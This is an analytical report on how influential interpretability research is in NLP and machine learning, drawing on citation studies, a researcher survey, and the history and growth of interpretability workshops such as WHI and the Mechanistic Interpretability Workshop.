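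To compare tracks, they calculated how often a randomly chosen interpretability paper has more citations than a randomly chosen paper from another track in the same year. Unlike an average, this measure doesn't depend on a few famous papers. In 2023, interpretability papers had more citations than machine translation papers in 57.1% of comparisons, a modest advantage given that 50% would mean no difference. Only the ethics and large language model tracks did better than interpretability that year.

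Most citations to interpretability papers also came from outside the track. When Mosbach and colleagues checked their classifier against papers they had labelled by hand, every paper it classified as interpretability was correctly classified, but it found only 42% of the interpretability papers. They regard this as making their results conservative, but it inflates the share of citations from outside the track. If 50 of 100 citations really came from interpretability papers, the classifier would recognise 21 of them and count the other 29 as outside citations, so the outside share would appear to be 79% instead of 50%.

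They also repeated the analysis using only ACL and EMNLP papers, whose real tracks they knew, which makes this result more reliable. Interpretability papers there received 2,283 citations, of which 846 came from other interpretability papers and the remaining 63% from outside. That share may still be somewhat high, because interpretability papers in other tracks count as outsiders. In the full graph, interpretability was around the middle of the tracks in how much its papers cited one another.

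Interest also varied by track. In the large language models track, 11.2% of references to papers in this smaller graph were to interpretability papers, compared with 1.3% in the sentiment analysis track.

### What does "central" mean?

Mosbach and colleagues also report that interpretability is central to the field. They measured this by betweenness centrality, which is higher for papers that connect other papers. For a paper v, it is

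BC(v) = Σ σ_st(v) / σ_st

where the sum runs over all pairs of other papers s and t, σ_st is the number of shortest paths between them, and σ_st(v) is the number of those paths that pass through v. For example, a 2023 paper on biased chatbots might cite a 2021 analysis of BERT, which cites a 2020 paper on parsing. If the chatbot paper doesn't cite the parsing paper itself, and there is no other path as short, then this pair adds 1 to the score of the analysis. If there were a second path of the same length through another paper, the pair would add a half.

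The median interpretability paper scored 1.23 × 10⁻⁷, second only to the median paper on large language models, at 1.95 × 10⁻⁷. Scores this small are normal in a large graph when the sum is divided by the number of pairs. Some tracks had a median of zero, so at least half of their papers did not connect any other papers.

It makes sense that interpretability scores well here. A paper on how BERT represents syntax is relevant to both linguistics and machine learning, and researchers in either field may cite it. But a paper can connect the two fields without changing what anyone in them does. The measure counts a passing mention in an introduction the same as a citation for the idea on which the whole paper rests.

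### Citation and use

A citation doesn't always show that the earlier work influenced the paper citing it. For example, a paper presenting a faster translation model might mention in its first paragraph earlier work on what such models know about grammar, but the model would be the same without that mention. Mosbach and colleagues found that people cite influential interpretability papers most often as background, then for their methods, and least often to compare results. The most cited papers in other areas are cited most often for their methods.

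They therefore looked more closely at 556 papers, and two of the researchers labelled each paper's themes by hand from its title and abstract. The set contained the 50 most cited interpretability papers, the 50 most cited other papers, and 456 papers from outside interpretability that at least one of the ten most cited interpretability papers had "highly influenced". Semantic Scholar's software assigned the "highly influenced" label, so it is an estimate.

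Over a third of the 456 papers proposed a new method. Some of these methods were new ways to use examples in a prompt, and they drew on research into why such examples help. This is good evidence against the claim that interpretability never leads to better models. Other cases are less convincing. Several papers that propose ways to reduce bias cite datasets that test models for stereotypes. These datasets count as interpretability only because the definition is so broad, and someone who thinks of interpretability as looking inside a model would call them evaluation.

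The results for the 50 most cited papers outside interpretability were more mixed. These papers often cite interpretability work, and it highly influenced 22 of them. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that interpretability probably doesn't drive the most influential work in the field. This seems right, though 22 out of 50 is a lot relative to the track's share of papers, which is about 5%. Judging whether it is high or low for a track would require the same count for others, such as machine translation or semantics.

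### The survey

Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people between March and June 2024, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. Of that group, 60% said interpretability gave them research ideas, and 65% said it had changed their view of what models can and can't do. Their median answer on how often they used its concepts in daily work was "sometimes". Only nine respondents in the whole survey said it had no influence on their work.

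Survey answers are closer to evidence of use than citations are, but they depend on who responded. Mosbach and colleagues advertised the survey on mailing lists, on social media and within their own networks, and people with no interest in interpretability had little reason to complete a twelve-minute survey about it. PhD students made up 41% of the respondents, while five were full professors and one was a practitioner outside research. The sample probably leans towards people who like interpretability, since 133 of 138 respondents called it important.

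About 72% of respondents called interpretability very important for work on bias and other social effects of models, partly because the survey had just told them that interpretability includes "analyzing model bias". One respondent objected that the questions were about whether interpretability is useful at all, when the harder question is whether it is the best use of limited time.

Most respondents thought that progress over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability, though not impossible. Those who worked on interpretability, or read the most of it, gave it *less* credit than the others did. A friendly sample doesn't easily explain this, since insiders promoting their subject would be expected to give it more credit. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that insiders may know the field better, or that outsiders see only its best papers.

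Of the five areas in the survey, respondents were most sceptical about interpretability's value for engineering large language models, where 31% said it was not important. When asked what was missing, a quarter of those who answered wanted a more unified picture of how models work, and the next most common complaints were about a lack of practical use. A few, including one who wrote "It's cool! That's enough for me," rejected the premise that interpretability has to improve anything.

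Mosbach and colleagues built their graph from ACL and EMNLP papers, so they didn't measure the influence of BlackboxNLP's own papers, and their results don't allow a comparison between workshop papers and similar papers in the track. They also left out interpretability papers from ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR, and the blog posts in which the MI community published much of its work. Their findings are therefore mainly about the older NLP interpretability community, which by 2023 had a regular place at its main conferences and readers well beyond its own track.

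## Which other interpretability workshops have the machine learning conferences held?

The general machine learning conferences held interpretability meetings before BlackboxNLP existed. The Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI) first met at ICML in New York on 23 June 2016, eight years before the first MI Workshop. WHI was as much about the people who receive explanations as about the models. The *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2016) list five invited speakers, including the economist Susan Athey and the psychologist Jacob Feldman.

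### Explanations that people can use

The organisers of ICML's second *Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI)* wanted models that were both interpretable and accurate. Doctors choosing treatments, judges deciding sentences and executives deciding which markets to enter increasingly relied on models trained on past data, but the most accurate models were often too complex for them to inspect. The organisers thought that decision makers would only adopt and trust models they could understand.

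Deep neural networks appeared in only one of the workshop's ten topics, as an example of a black-box model. Other topics included rule learning, the psychology of how people learn concepts, and generalized additive models. A model of this last kind might predict a patient's risk like this:

risk score = b + f₁(age) + f₂(blood pressure) + f₃(temperature)

Here b is a constant and each f is a curve learned from data. A doctor can look at f₁, see how much the model adds for being 80 rather than 50, and object if the curve makes no medical sense. The drawback is that the model doesn't account for combinations of factors unless its designer adds terms for them.

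Now suppose the hospital uses a deep network, which has no such curves, and the network predicts a high risk for one patient. People could want to know different things about this prediction.

| Question | What an answer might look like | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Can the doctor understand and use the explanation? | "Mainly her age and her low blood pressure" | See whether doctors decide better with the explanation |
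| Which training data led to the prediction? | A list of similar past patients | Retrain the network without them and see whether the prediction changes |
| How does the network compute the prediction? | A set of components and what each one does | Disable or alter components and see whether the prediction changes as expected |

WHI was mostly about explanations that people can use, while reverse engineering, the narrow technical sense of mechanistic interpretability, is about how the network computes its output. An explanation that is good for one purpose can be bad for the other. A short list of reasons might help the doctor even if the network worked in a different way, while a correct account of several hundred components would be useless to her at the bedside. This is partly why the two kinds of research could go on at the same conferences for years with little contact.

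### Interpretability at NIPS in 2017

In December 2017, NeurIPS (then called NIPS) hosted a symposium and a workshop on interpretability. The symposium's organisers wanted to "broadly engage the machine learning community", according to NeurIPS's *Interpretable Machine Learning*, and to connect lines of work usually considered separately. They suggested, for example, that if researchers could see what structure a crime-prediction model had learned, they might learn about the causes of crime and help design better policies. The organisers also planned to launch a challenge with new benchmarks for interpretable learning.

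One panel, NeurIPS's *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017), was a moderated debate on topics chosen in advance. LeCun was one of the best-known researchers in deep learning, and Caruana had spoken at the first WHI. So the general conferences had not ignored interpretability before the MI community arrived. The symposium's organisers were already trying to reach mainstream researchers, though having a prominent panellist doesn't show how many of those researchers changed what they worked on.

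The NeurIPS workshop *Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning* (2017) was closer to today's interpretability research because it dealt only with deep networks. The organisers noted that several workshops had already covered related topics, but they thought that the theory was still missing and that the methods' practical usefulness "still needs to be demonstrated". They added "Now what?" to the title and invited speakers from computer vision, language processing, neuroscience and medicine to discuss applications.

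These organisers cared about engineers as well as doctors. An engineer who can visualise what a network has learned might find biases in its training data or see why one architecture does better than another. So explaining a model to its users and studying its internals were never entirely separate.

The fifth WHI took place on 17 July 2020. ICML described the workshop's aims in almost the same words as in 2017, adding a sentence about links to machine reasoning and planning. The series seems to have stopped there, and its organisers don't appear to have published a reason. They may have stopped applying, or ICML may have preferred other proposals, so the end of the series isn't good evidence that interest had declined.

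### Data attribution and interventions

*Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Workshops* (Salim, Han and colleagues, 2024) lists 56 workshops chosen from 204 proposals. At least three were about interpretability: "Interpretable AI: Past, Present and Future", "Attributing Model Behavior at Scale", and "Foundation Model Interventions" (MINT). A foundation model is a large model, such as a language model, that people adapt to many tasks.

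Research on data attribution traces a model's behaviour back to its training data, as in the middle row of the table above. The direct way to measure the effect of one training example is to retrain the model without it. This is impractical for a large model with billions of examples, so researchers use methods such as influence functions, which estimate the effect without retraining. In 2017 Koh and Liang used them to find training examples with wrong labels. Pang Wei Koh was an invited speaker at WHI that August, according to the *Proceedings of the 2017 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2017). This line of work was therefore also represented at the general conferences well before the MI Workshop.

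The MINT workshop (2024) was much closer to the MI Workshop. It invited work on the inner workings of foundation models, on altering their knowledge or behaviour, and on efficient methods of adapting them to new tasks. Papers were non-archival and at most four pages long, and authors could submit work that was under review elsewhere. Neel Nanda was on the closing panel. NeurIPS lists 33 posters, six of which have "steering" in the title. Of the others, one was about editing concepts inside time-series forecasting models and another was about image generators.

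Someone who works on adapting models efficiently could attend MINT without thinking of it as an interpretability workshop. This gave MINT a better chance than most of attracting new people, but we can't tell from a list of posters whether it did. The organisers don't report how many papers they received or how many people came.

### Actionable Interpretability

The Actionable Interpretability workshop at ICML 2025 returned to the question of usefulness. It invited papers on practical applications and comparisons with ordinary techniques such as prompting and fine-tuning (training a finished model a little further). It also invited papers that questioned whether interpretability should aim to be useful at all.

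ICML's published programme lists 89 posters, so by that measure this event was much larger than MINT. It also brought together people from several parts of the subfield. Been Kim, an organiser of WHI in 2020, gave the first invited talk. Afra Alishahi and Grzegorz Chrupała, two of BlackboxNLP's founders, co-wrote a poster, and Nanda co-wrote three. At least four posters dealt with medicine, and Byron Wallace gave a talk called "What (if anything) can interpretability do for healthcare?".

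The discussions partly led to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, a position paper by Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026). They call interpretability research actionable if its findings guide decisions towards a goal other than interpretability, such as making a model safer or more accurate. They distinguish how precisely the research describes the action from how well anyone has tested it. A method for editing a fact in a model, with instructions and tests of whether the edit works, scores high on both, while a remark that a result "could inform safety research" scores low on both.

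For 21.8% of the workshop's submissions, at least one reviewer explicitly said the work was not actionable enough. That figure could be too high if the other reviewers of those papers disagreed, or too low if reviewers had the same doubts about other papers but didn't write them down. The share would probably be higher among interpretability papers in general, since these were all submitted to a workshop about being actionable.

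Orgad and colleagues blame this partly on incentives, because reviewers will accept a new method without a demonstrated use and may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. They also cite AxBench, a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did. These are fairly damaging admissions from people with a stake in the subject, as the twelve authors include all seven organisers of the workshop's next edition and four speakers from the first.

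The LessWrong post *is interpretability for control or for science*, by an attendee, describes the workshop's closing panel. Someone asked how to make interpretability more interesting to researchers in other fields, who often think it isn't very useful. One panellist answered, not very seriously, that there was no need to convince anyone. The question suggests that at least some participants didn't think the workshop had solved the problem of reaching outsiders.

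The next edition is scheduled for 9 October 2026 in San Francisco, at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM). The Workshop on Actionable Interpretability (2026) gives no reason for the move from ICML, but limited space there may have been a reason. Neu and Paquette, who chose ICML's 2026 workshops, thought all of the roughly 70 proposals on their shortlist would have made great workshops, but had to reject more than a third of them. In some cases they had to choose between a returning group and a new group with the same topic.

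### Mechanistic interpretability for vision

Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision took place in 2025 at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), the main conference for research on images and video. Its organisers argued for the workshop in a funding request on Manifund, a crowdfunding website. They wrote that interpretability workshops at machine learning conferences were very popular but dealt mostly with language models, and that they knew of no earlier workshop on mechanistic interpretability at a vision conference.

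CVPR workshops already covered explainable AI. The organisers argued that those workshops didn't focus on the computation inside a vision model, while theirs would examine the algorithm the network had learned, which is the same distinction as in the table above. But they were arguing for a new workshop, so they had a reason to make the contrast look as large as possible.

The papers at CVPR's *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* workshop (2025) were more varied than its name suggests. The call for papers offered one track with published proceedings, limited to four pages, and another for work that had already appeared elsewhere or at CVPR itself. The proceedings track has eleven papers. Some are clearly mechanistic, such as one on separating the several concepts that a single channel of a network responds to. But two are about generating or analysing medical images with existing models,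 and one is about producing images that activate chosen parts of the human visual cortex. So at least some authors came from neighbouring areas, although they may have worked on interpretability before.

The name lasted for one edition. In 2026 a follow-up workshop called How Do Vision Models Work (HOW) replaced it. Its stated scope is a broader scientific study of how vision models learn, represent and reason. The documented reason for the change is that the organisers wanted to include more than mechanistic analysis.

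### INTERPLAY

INTERPLAY, another workshop outside the MI series, accepted papers mainly about the internals of language models. One of them, by Jamaa and colleagues, tested a method borrowed from neuroscience on 11 language models and 5 models that handle both text and images:

1. Give the model pairs of contrasting tasks, for example ones that do and don't require reasoning about what another person believes.
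2. Find the units in the network that respond most strongly to the task of interest.
3. Disable these units and measure how much the model's accuracy falls.
4. Disable randomly chosen units, and units that hardly respond, for comparison.

If the method finds the right units, disabling them should do the most damage. However, disabling units that hardly responded sometimes did more damage. Units selected for mathematics also often mattered more for reasoning about beliefs than the units selected for reasoning about beliefs. A workshop on practical applications might have had less reason to accept this useful negative result.

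Other papers on INTERPLAY's list would have suited BlackboxNLP. For example, Li and Subramani trained probes on 16 models, from BERT to recent language models, to see where the models represent a word's dictionary form and its grammatical endings. Two of BlackboxNLP's organisers, Martin Tutek and Yonatan Belinkov, also had a paper at INTERPLAY. The workshop gave the NLP interpretability community another place to meet, and few of its accepted papers seem to come from people in unrelated fields.

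### What a workshop costs and who pays

Tamar Rott Shaham, the main organiser of the vision workshop, wanted extra money for a social dinner, though the funding request doesn't include a full budget. Nanda, who had suggested that the organisers apply, wrote that the workshop would happen regardless of funding, but he was happy to give "a bit of funding" for extras such as dinners for speakers, organisers and other notable people. Rott Shaham's Manifund account shows a $1,500 donation to the workshop and a withdrawal of the same amount.

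The request lists eight organisers and seven speakers and panellists. If they all went to one dinner, $1,500 would come to $100 each. The $1,500 was obviously a small part of the event's cost, most of which other people paid.

NeurIPS publishes more detail about its workshops, though CVPR's arrangements may differ. In *NeurIPS 2026 Call for Workshops*, Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues (2026) promise each workshop a room, basic microphones, poster boards, live streaming and five full registrations. NeurIPS doesn't pay for organisers' or speakers' travel. Organisers or their sponsors pay for catering, extra furniture and extra microphones.

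If a workshop had fifteen organisers and speakers, as the vision workshop did, five free registrations would leave ten people to pay for themselves or find someone else to pay. Many would attend the conference anyway, with a university or company paying. The organisers work unpaid, and their time is probably worth more than any of the workshop's expenses.

A workshop is therefore a cheap way for a funder to support a subfield. Nanda gave this as his reason for donating, calling workshops at top conferences a fairly high-leverage way for people to form connections and for junior researchers to meet senior ones. He also said he wanted a thriving academic field and considered mechanistic interpretability an impactful part of AI safety. He argued for strengthening a community and didn't mention persuading sceptics from elsewhere. But his reasons for a small donation towards dinners are weak evidence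 of why the workshop existed.

### The NeurIPS 2026 programme

NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops from 454 valid proposals for December, spread over Sydney, Paris and Atlanta. Five have interpretability or a close relative as their main subject, judging by their titles:

- Interpretability as a Science, on rigorous foundations for understanding large language models (Sydney)
- Interpreting Agent Behavior, on human-centred ways of understanding AI agents, which act on a user's behalf (Sydney)
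- XAI4Science, on explainable AI for scientific discovery (Sydney)
- the third edition of Attributing Model Behavior at Scale (Sydney)
- Interpretability for Discovery, on finding new knowledge inside AI models (Atlanta)

Two of the five are about learning something new about the world from a model. The organisers of a 2025 ICLR workshop had a similar aim, which they applied to weather and climate, healthcare and materials science. If a network predicts the properties of new materials better than any theory does, researchers who find out what it relies on might learn some physics. The NIPS 2017 organisers had already made this argument about crime and biology, so the idea is older than most of the methods people now use to pursue it.

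The number of interpretability workshops rose from three in 2024 to five, but the whole programme grew from 56 workshops to 102, so interpretability's share stayed at around 5%. Interpretability proposals could still have risen faster than that, because the chairs try to balance research areas.

### Subject areas at the main conferences

NeurIPS has no separate heading for interpretability. Its 2025 call for papers, partly reproduced in MyHuiban's *Conference Information*, lists it as an example under "Social and economic aspects of machine learning", alongside fairness, privacy and safety. ICML puts it under trustworthy machine learning. These headings suit WHI's focus on doctors and judges better than a study of attention heads, which a researcher might well submit under deep learning or language models instead. Even a full breakdown of submissions by area would therefore miss some interpretability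 papers at both conferences.

ICLR (2026) received 19,525 submissions and accepted 5,357, or 27%. An unofficial count, with a slightly higher total, lists 689 submissions (3.5%) under explainable AI. If ICLR accepted these at its overall rate, about 190 entered the main conference, more than six times the number of full papers at BlackboxNLP in 2025. ACL's interpretability track received a similar share in 2020, 3.1% of the submissions that went to review.

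It is unclear when ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML first listed interpretability among their subjects, so the headings can't show whether the listings or the workshops came first. They do show that by 2025 an author could submit an interpretability paper to any of the three main conferences without having to argue that it belonged there.

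## How did the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop start and grow?

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop first met on 27 July 2024, at ICML in Vienna. The community behind it was a few years older. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it in public in 2020, in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers about image classifiers. He wanted to distinguish this work on circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that matter most for a classifier's decision and which many researchers had come to distrust. Some of the group then moved to Anthropic, and in 2021 they switched from studying image models to studying language models.

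### How the work circulated before 2024

For the first few years, until mid-2023, MI researchers shared most of their work on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, on Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only meetings, rather than through academic publishing. Many had come from outside language processing, or from outside machine learning, because they thought language models might threaten humanity's survival and that understanding these models better would help. Some people in the same circles argued against publishing the work because it might help others build more dangerous systems.

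Saphra and Wiegreffe think this led to a misunderstanding. MI researchers may have assumed that NLP interpretability researchers were absent from the forums because they weren't interested, but many NLP interpretability researchers didn't know that the MI community was growing there.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) shows how informal the publishing could be. The company's interpretability team described ideas it was still developing and minor points it would probably never write a paper about. It asked readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. One note was about superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so that the features overlap. The team was trying to separate them with dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. A flurry of follow-up work began when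 Anthropic reported promising results with sparse autoencoders later that year. People who read only conference proceedings had no early notice of this work, which Anthropic had described on its website.

The best-documented meeting from this period took place at MIT on 6 and 7 May 2023. The sign-up form, MIT's *Artificial Neuroscience Conference Registration*, offered free printing of accepted posters, let guests request a hotel room and travel costs, and mentioned tentative plans for a dinner cruise in Boston Harbor. The subject was mechanistic interpretability, but at least one speaker went well beyond it. Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe AGI*, sketched how mathematical proof could keep very capable future AI systems safe.

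A forum post can appear the day its author finishes it, and a funded meeting costs its guests almost nothing. However, a post doesn't count for much with a hiring committee, and someone outside the community would have had to hear about the MIT meeting and get an invitation.

By 2023 some MI researchers were also publishing at academic conferences, so the Vienna workshop wasn't the community's first contact with them.

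### Why start a new workshop?

The organisers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) wrote that much of the work still took place in "relatively disparate circles". Industry and academia had separate threads of research, each with slightly different notation and terminology. The organisers wanted to bring the two together to discuss recent progress and agree on what the field was trying to do.

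The methods for swapping activations illustrate the problem. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher wants to know where in the network the model keeps track of which building the sentence is about:

1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower sentence and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum sentence, but at one layer and one word put in the saved activations instead.
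3. See whether the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris". If it does, the saved activations carried information that the model uses to answer.
4. Repeat this for other layers and words.

This is usually called activation patching. The organisers listed several variants from different groups, including interchange interventions, causal tracing, path patching and causal scrubbing. In causal tracing, the researcher first adds noise to the name of the building, so that the model no longer gives the right answer, and then restores the original activations one place at a time. In path patching, the researcher changes only the information that passes along a chosen route between components. The methods have a lot in common, but someone who had learned one could easily miss papers about another.

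Nanda's 2022 guide credited activation patching to a paper from that year, but Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that two groups had applied it to neural networks by 2020. Atticus Geiger, who led one of the earlier papers, joined Nanda as an organiser of the 2024 workshop.

This is a good reason to hold a joint meeting, but BlackboxNLP had already been running for six years. Its organisers had also tried to attract the MI community. In 2023, Yonatan Belinkov publicly asked MI researchers to submit to BlackboxNLP and to the interpretability tracks at the language conferences, and that year's panel on mechanistic interpretability had the same purpose. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, BlackboxNLP and ACL still struggled to engage MI researchers, who preferred general machine learning conferences and new workshops. Nanda conceded at the panel that MI researchers had tried to engage with academic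 conferences, but not with the specialised language venues.

One obstacle was ACL's preprint policy, which restricted when authors could post a paper online. This would have bothered people used to posting results as soon as they had them. ACL had dropped the restriction by 2024.

Another likely reason is that the organisers didn't see their subject as part of language processing. They asked how well existing findings carried over to vision, audio, protein folding and reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error). A paper on a network that predicts protein structures would fit at ICML but look odd at EMNLP. The organisers didn't mention BlackboxNLP when they explained why a workshop was needed, so it's unclear whether they considered joining it.

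### Vienna, July 2024

The first edition had seven organisers. Neel Nanda worked at Google DeepMind, Fazl Barez at Oxford, Mor Geva at Tel Aviv University, Max Tegmark at MIT and Atticus Geiger at a research group called Pr(Ai)²R. Lawrence Chan and Kayo Yin were PhD students at Berkeley. *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, the entry in ICML's programme, lists only six of them, leaving out Geiger. The workshop was meant to connect industry and academia, but most of the organisers were academics. One of them, Geva, was also a visiting researcher at Google.

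The organisers received 143 submissions and accepted 93 (65%). BlackboxNLP received about half as many submissions for its first edition, and 99 in 2025. The comparison somewhat favours the MI Workshop because all its papers were non-archival.

The day had six and a half hours of programme, not counting lunch and coffee. Accepted papers took up four of those hours, split evenly between posters and short talks. The invited talks and the welcome took an hour and a half, and a panel took the remaining hour. The organisers had also planned a hands-on tutorial on TransformerLens, a software package for studying language models, but it doesn't appear in the schedule.

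David Bau of Northeastern University gave the first talk. Asma Ghandeharioun of Google and Chris Olah gave the other two, Olah remotely. The panel looks like a deliberate attempt to mix the separate communities. The panellists were Naomi Saphra, a long-standing NLP interpretability researcher; Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind, who had worked on finding circuits automatically; Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a non-profit group that releases open language models; and Geiger. Later that year, Saphra and Wiegreffe published *Mechanistic?*, which criticized the split between the two communities and argued that they should connect.

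The workshop was also much easier to get into than the MIT meeting. The organisers welcomed people from all backgrounds, with or without research experience, and anyone with a ticket for ICML's workshops could attend. The evening social was invitation-only, though people could apply. But attendees had to pay for the ticket and get themselves to Vienna, whereas MIT's guests could have their costs covered. The money the organisers advertised was a total of $1,750 in prizes for the three best papers.

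### San Diego, December 2025

The second edition took place on 7 December 2025 at NeurIPS and received 320 submissions. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) now had 13 organisers. Five had also organised the first edition, while Geva and Tegmark had left. The new members included an operations lead and the London director of MATS, a training programme that brings many people into AI-safety research. The volunteer team of researchers was becoming more like a standing organisation, with members whose main jobs were in operations and management.

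The organisers also changed how they described the workshop's purpose. They dropped the claims that industry and academia worked apart and used different terms. They now wrote that the field had sizable communities in academia, industry and independent research, and that they wanted to bring together diverse perspectives from it. Someone probably just rewrote the text for a larger field, though the first workshop may have helped to close the gap.

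All three keynote speakers worked mainly outside universities. Olah, of Anthropic, gave *Reflections on Interpretability* (2025), again remotely. Sarah Schwettmann of Transluce, a research lab she co-founded, gave *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025). Been Kim of Google DeepMind gave *Towards a Pareto Frontier of Interpretability* (2025), a 15-minute talk covering 15 years of research.

Kim came from a different tradition. She had helped organise the Workshop on Human Interpretability in 2020, and in 2018 she had published a set of tests for saliency maps with Julius Adebayo, one of the new organisers in 2025. That paper was part of the growing scepticism about saliency methods when Olah coined his term. So the workshop was now bringing in people from an older line of interpretability research in computer vision, as well as people from language processing. They already worked on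 interpretability, so their participation doesn't show that the workshop reached mainstream researchers.

In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, their description of the proposed third edition, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report that more than 600 people attended the second. They had an incentive to make the second edition look successful, and they didn't explain how attendees were counted. If the figure is roughly right, the workshop was large but drew only about one in fifty people at NeurIPS, based on the total attendance of 29,000 given in an attendee's post, *my trip to neurips 2025*. More than 600 people had also signed up for the first BlackboxNLP in 2018, at a much smaller conference.

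Two participants wrote about the day. One account, *my trip to neurips 2025*, is by someone who spent all of Sunday at the workshop and presented a poster there. The main talks covered difficulties that mechanistic interpretability had run into or possible ways forward, and the writer found them very interesting but not very uplifting. It was the writer's first academic conference in person. This is weak evidence that workshops attract new people, because the writer had just joined Timaeus, a research organisation with its own approach to AI safety, and came partly to meet other safety researchers.

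The other post, *NeurIPS 2025* (2025), is by someone who presented three papers and counted the talks by Olah and Kim among the best of the whole conference. One of the papers explained adversarial attacks, small deliberate changes to an input that make a network misclassify it, by superposition. The idea is easiest to see with a toy example. Suppose a network has two dimensions in which to store three features, and represents each feature as an arrow of length 1. The best it can do is to space the arrows evenly, 120 degrees apart. Any two of them then have a dot product of

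cos 120° = −0.5

If an attacker changes the input so that the activations move one unit along the first arrow, the readings for the other two features each fall by half a unit, even though those features have not changed in the image. With thousands of overlapping features, an attacker may find many small changes that add up to a wrong answer. A second paper studied how correlations in the data affect how features overlap. The third introduced a benchmark for methods that generate fluent text to activate a chosen feature inside a model.

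### Seoul, July 2026

The third edition, at ICML 2026, received 801 submissions, many of which appeared to be largely AI-written. ICML held its workshops in person on 10 and 11 July. This workshop had room for about 200 posters at the venue, so the organisers also accepted some papers as virtual posters.

Before the submission deadline, the website of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2026) listed six organisers. Nanda was the only one who had also organised the first edition. Andrew Lee, Andy Arditi and Anna Soligo had joined for the second, and J Rosser and Iván Arcuschin were new. This turnover makes it hard to see the workshop as the project of one fixed group, although Nanda's involvement throughout suggests that a lot depended on him.

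Part of Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's case for a third edition was that the subject was relevant to many of ICML's topics, because anyone who has trained or used a neural network has probably wondered how it works. They also planned a programme around a debate between pragmatic and ambitious approaches to the field. Neu and Paquette chose that year's ICML workshops themselves, without outside reviewers, so the proposal's acceptance shows that two well-informed people thought the workshop would interest ICML's attendees. This is weaker evidence of broad support than a community vote would be.

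| | ICML 2024 | NeurIPS 2025 | ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Vienna | San Diego | Seoul |
| Date | 27 July 2024 | 7 December 2025 | 10 or 11 July 2026 |
| Submissions | 143 | 320 | 801 |
| Accepted papers | 93 | missing | missing |
| Places for posters in the room | missing | missing | about 200 |
| Attendance | missing | over 600 | missing |
| Organisers | 7 | 13 | 6 (before the deadline) |
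| Invited speakers | Bau, Ghandeharioun, Olah | Olah, Kim, Schwettmann | missing |
| Cash prizes | $1,750 | missing | missing |

"Missing" means the organisers may have published the information but the table lacks it. It's unclear whether there will be a fourth edition. The workshop isn't among the interpretability workshops that NeurIPS accepted for December 2026, so a fourth edition at ICML or NeurIPS couldn't take place before 2027.

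### Which papers the workshop accepted

All three editions were non-archival and welcomed papers under review elsewhere. The main change was in how the organisers treated papers that another venue had already accepted.

In 2024, the organisers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop refused any paper that a peer-reviewed conference or journal had published or accepted, including papers from ICML's main conference a few days earlier. They accepted work from other non-archival workshops. In the 2026 call for papers, the organisers explicitly invited papers that ICML's main conference had accepted.

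The 2025 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop was held at NeurIPS in December. In August, it welcomed papers that were under review for the main conference, and some of these had probably been accepted there by the time the workshop met.

The 2024 rule kept the limited space for work that people couldn't see elsewhere at the conference. The newer rule helps specialists by bringing relevant papers together in one room. ICML accepted more than 3,000 papers in 2025, and the relevant ones are easy to miss among so many posters. But the newer rule also lets the workshop accept papers that had already succeeded without it.

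Other rules changed less. In 2024 authors could submit papers of up to four or eight pages, and the first call for the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) raised the longer limit to nine. The 2024 organisers already welcomed negative results, software, tutorials and position papers. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Reminder* (2025), sent the day before the deadline, described an "expanded scope" that also covered replications and critiques. The organisers were stricter about honesty, warning that they wouldn't accept papers that played down or left out significant limitations. They said they would judge papers partly on reproducibility, and they asked, but didn't require, first authors to review.

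### Did the workshop grow faster than the field?

Submissions rose 5.6-fold between 2024 and 2026. Machine learning conferences also grew quickly over this period, so some of the increase would have happened even if interpretability had not become more popular.

It helps to convert the figures into doubling times, because the editions weren't evenly spaced. If submissions rise from N₁ to N₂ over t months, the doubling time is

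T = t × ln 2 / ln(N₂/N₁)

Submissions rose from 143 at the first deadline to 320 at the second, 14.8 months later, and to 801 at the third, 8.5 months after that. The doubling time roughly halved, from about 12.7 months to about 6.4 months.

ICML as a whole received 12,107 submissions in 2025, according to the encyclopedia article on the conference, and 23,918 in 2026, according to Heidelberg University's *ICML 2026* (2026), a news item about an accepted paper. The second figure is second-hand, but if both are right, ICML's submissions had a doubling time of about 12.2 months, almost the same as the workshop's between its first two editions.

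If the workshop had grown at ICML's pace after August 2025, it would have received about 520 submissions in 2026. It received 801, so roughly a third of its submissions exceed what general growth would predict.

Without ICML's total for 2024, we can only estimate a range for the full two years. If ICML didn't grow between 2024 and 2025, its submissions doubled between 2024 and 2026, and at that rate the workshop would have gone from 143 submissions to about 280. If ICML grew as fast in the first year as in the second, its submissions rose 3.9-fold, and at that rate the workshop would have reached about 560. ICML's actual growth was probably between these two cases, since it is unlikely to have had no growth in the first year or to have doubled twice in a row. The workshop therefore probably grew between 1.4 and 2.8 times as much as ICML, and general growth doesn't explain somewhere between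 30% and 65% of its 2026 submissions.

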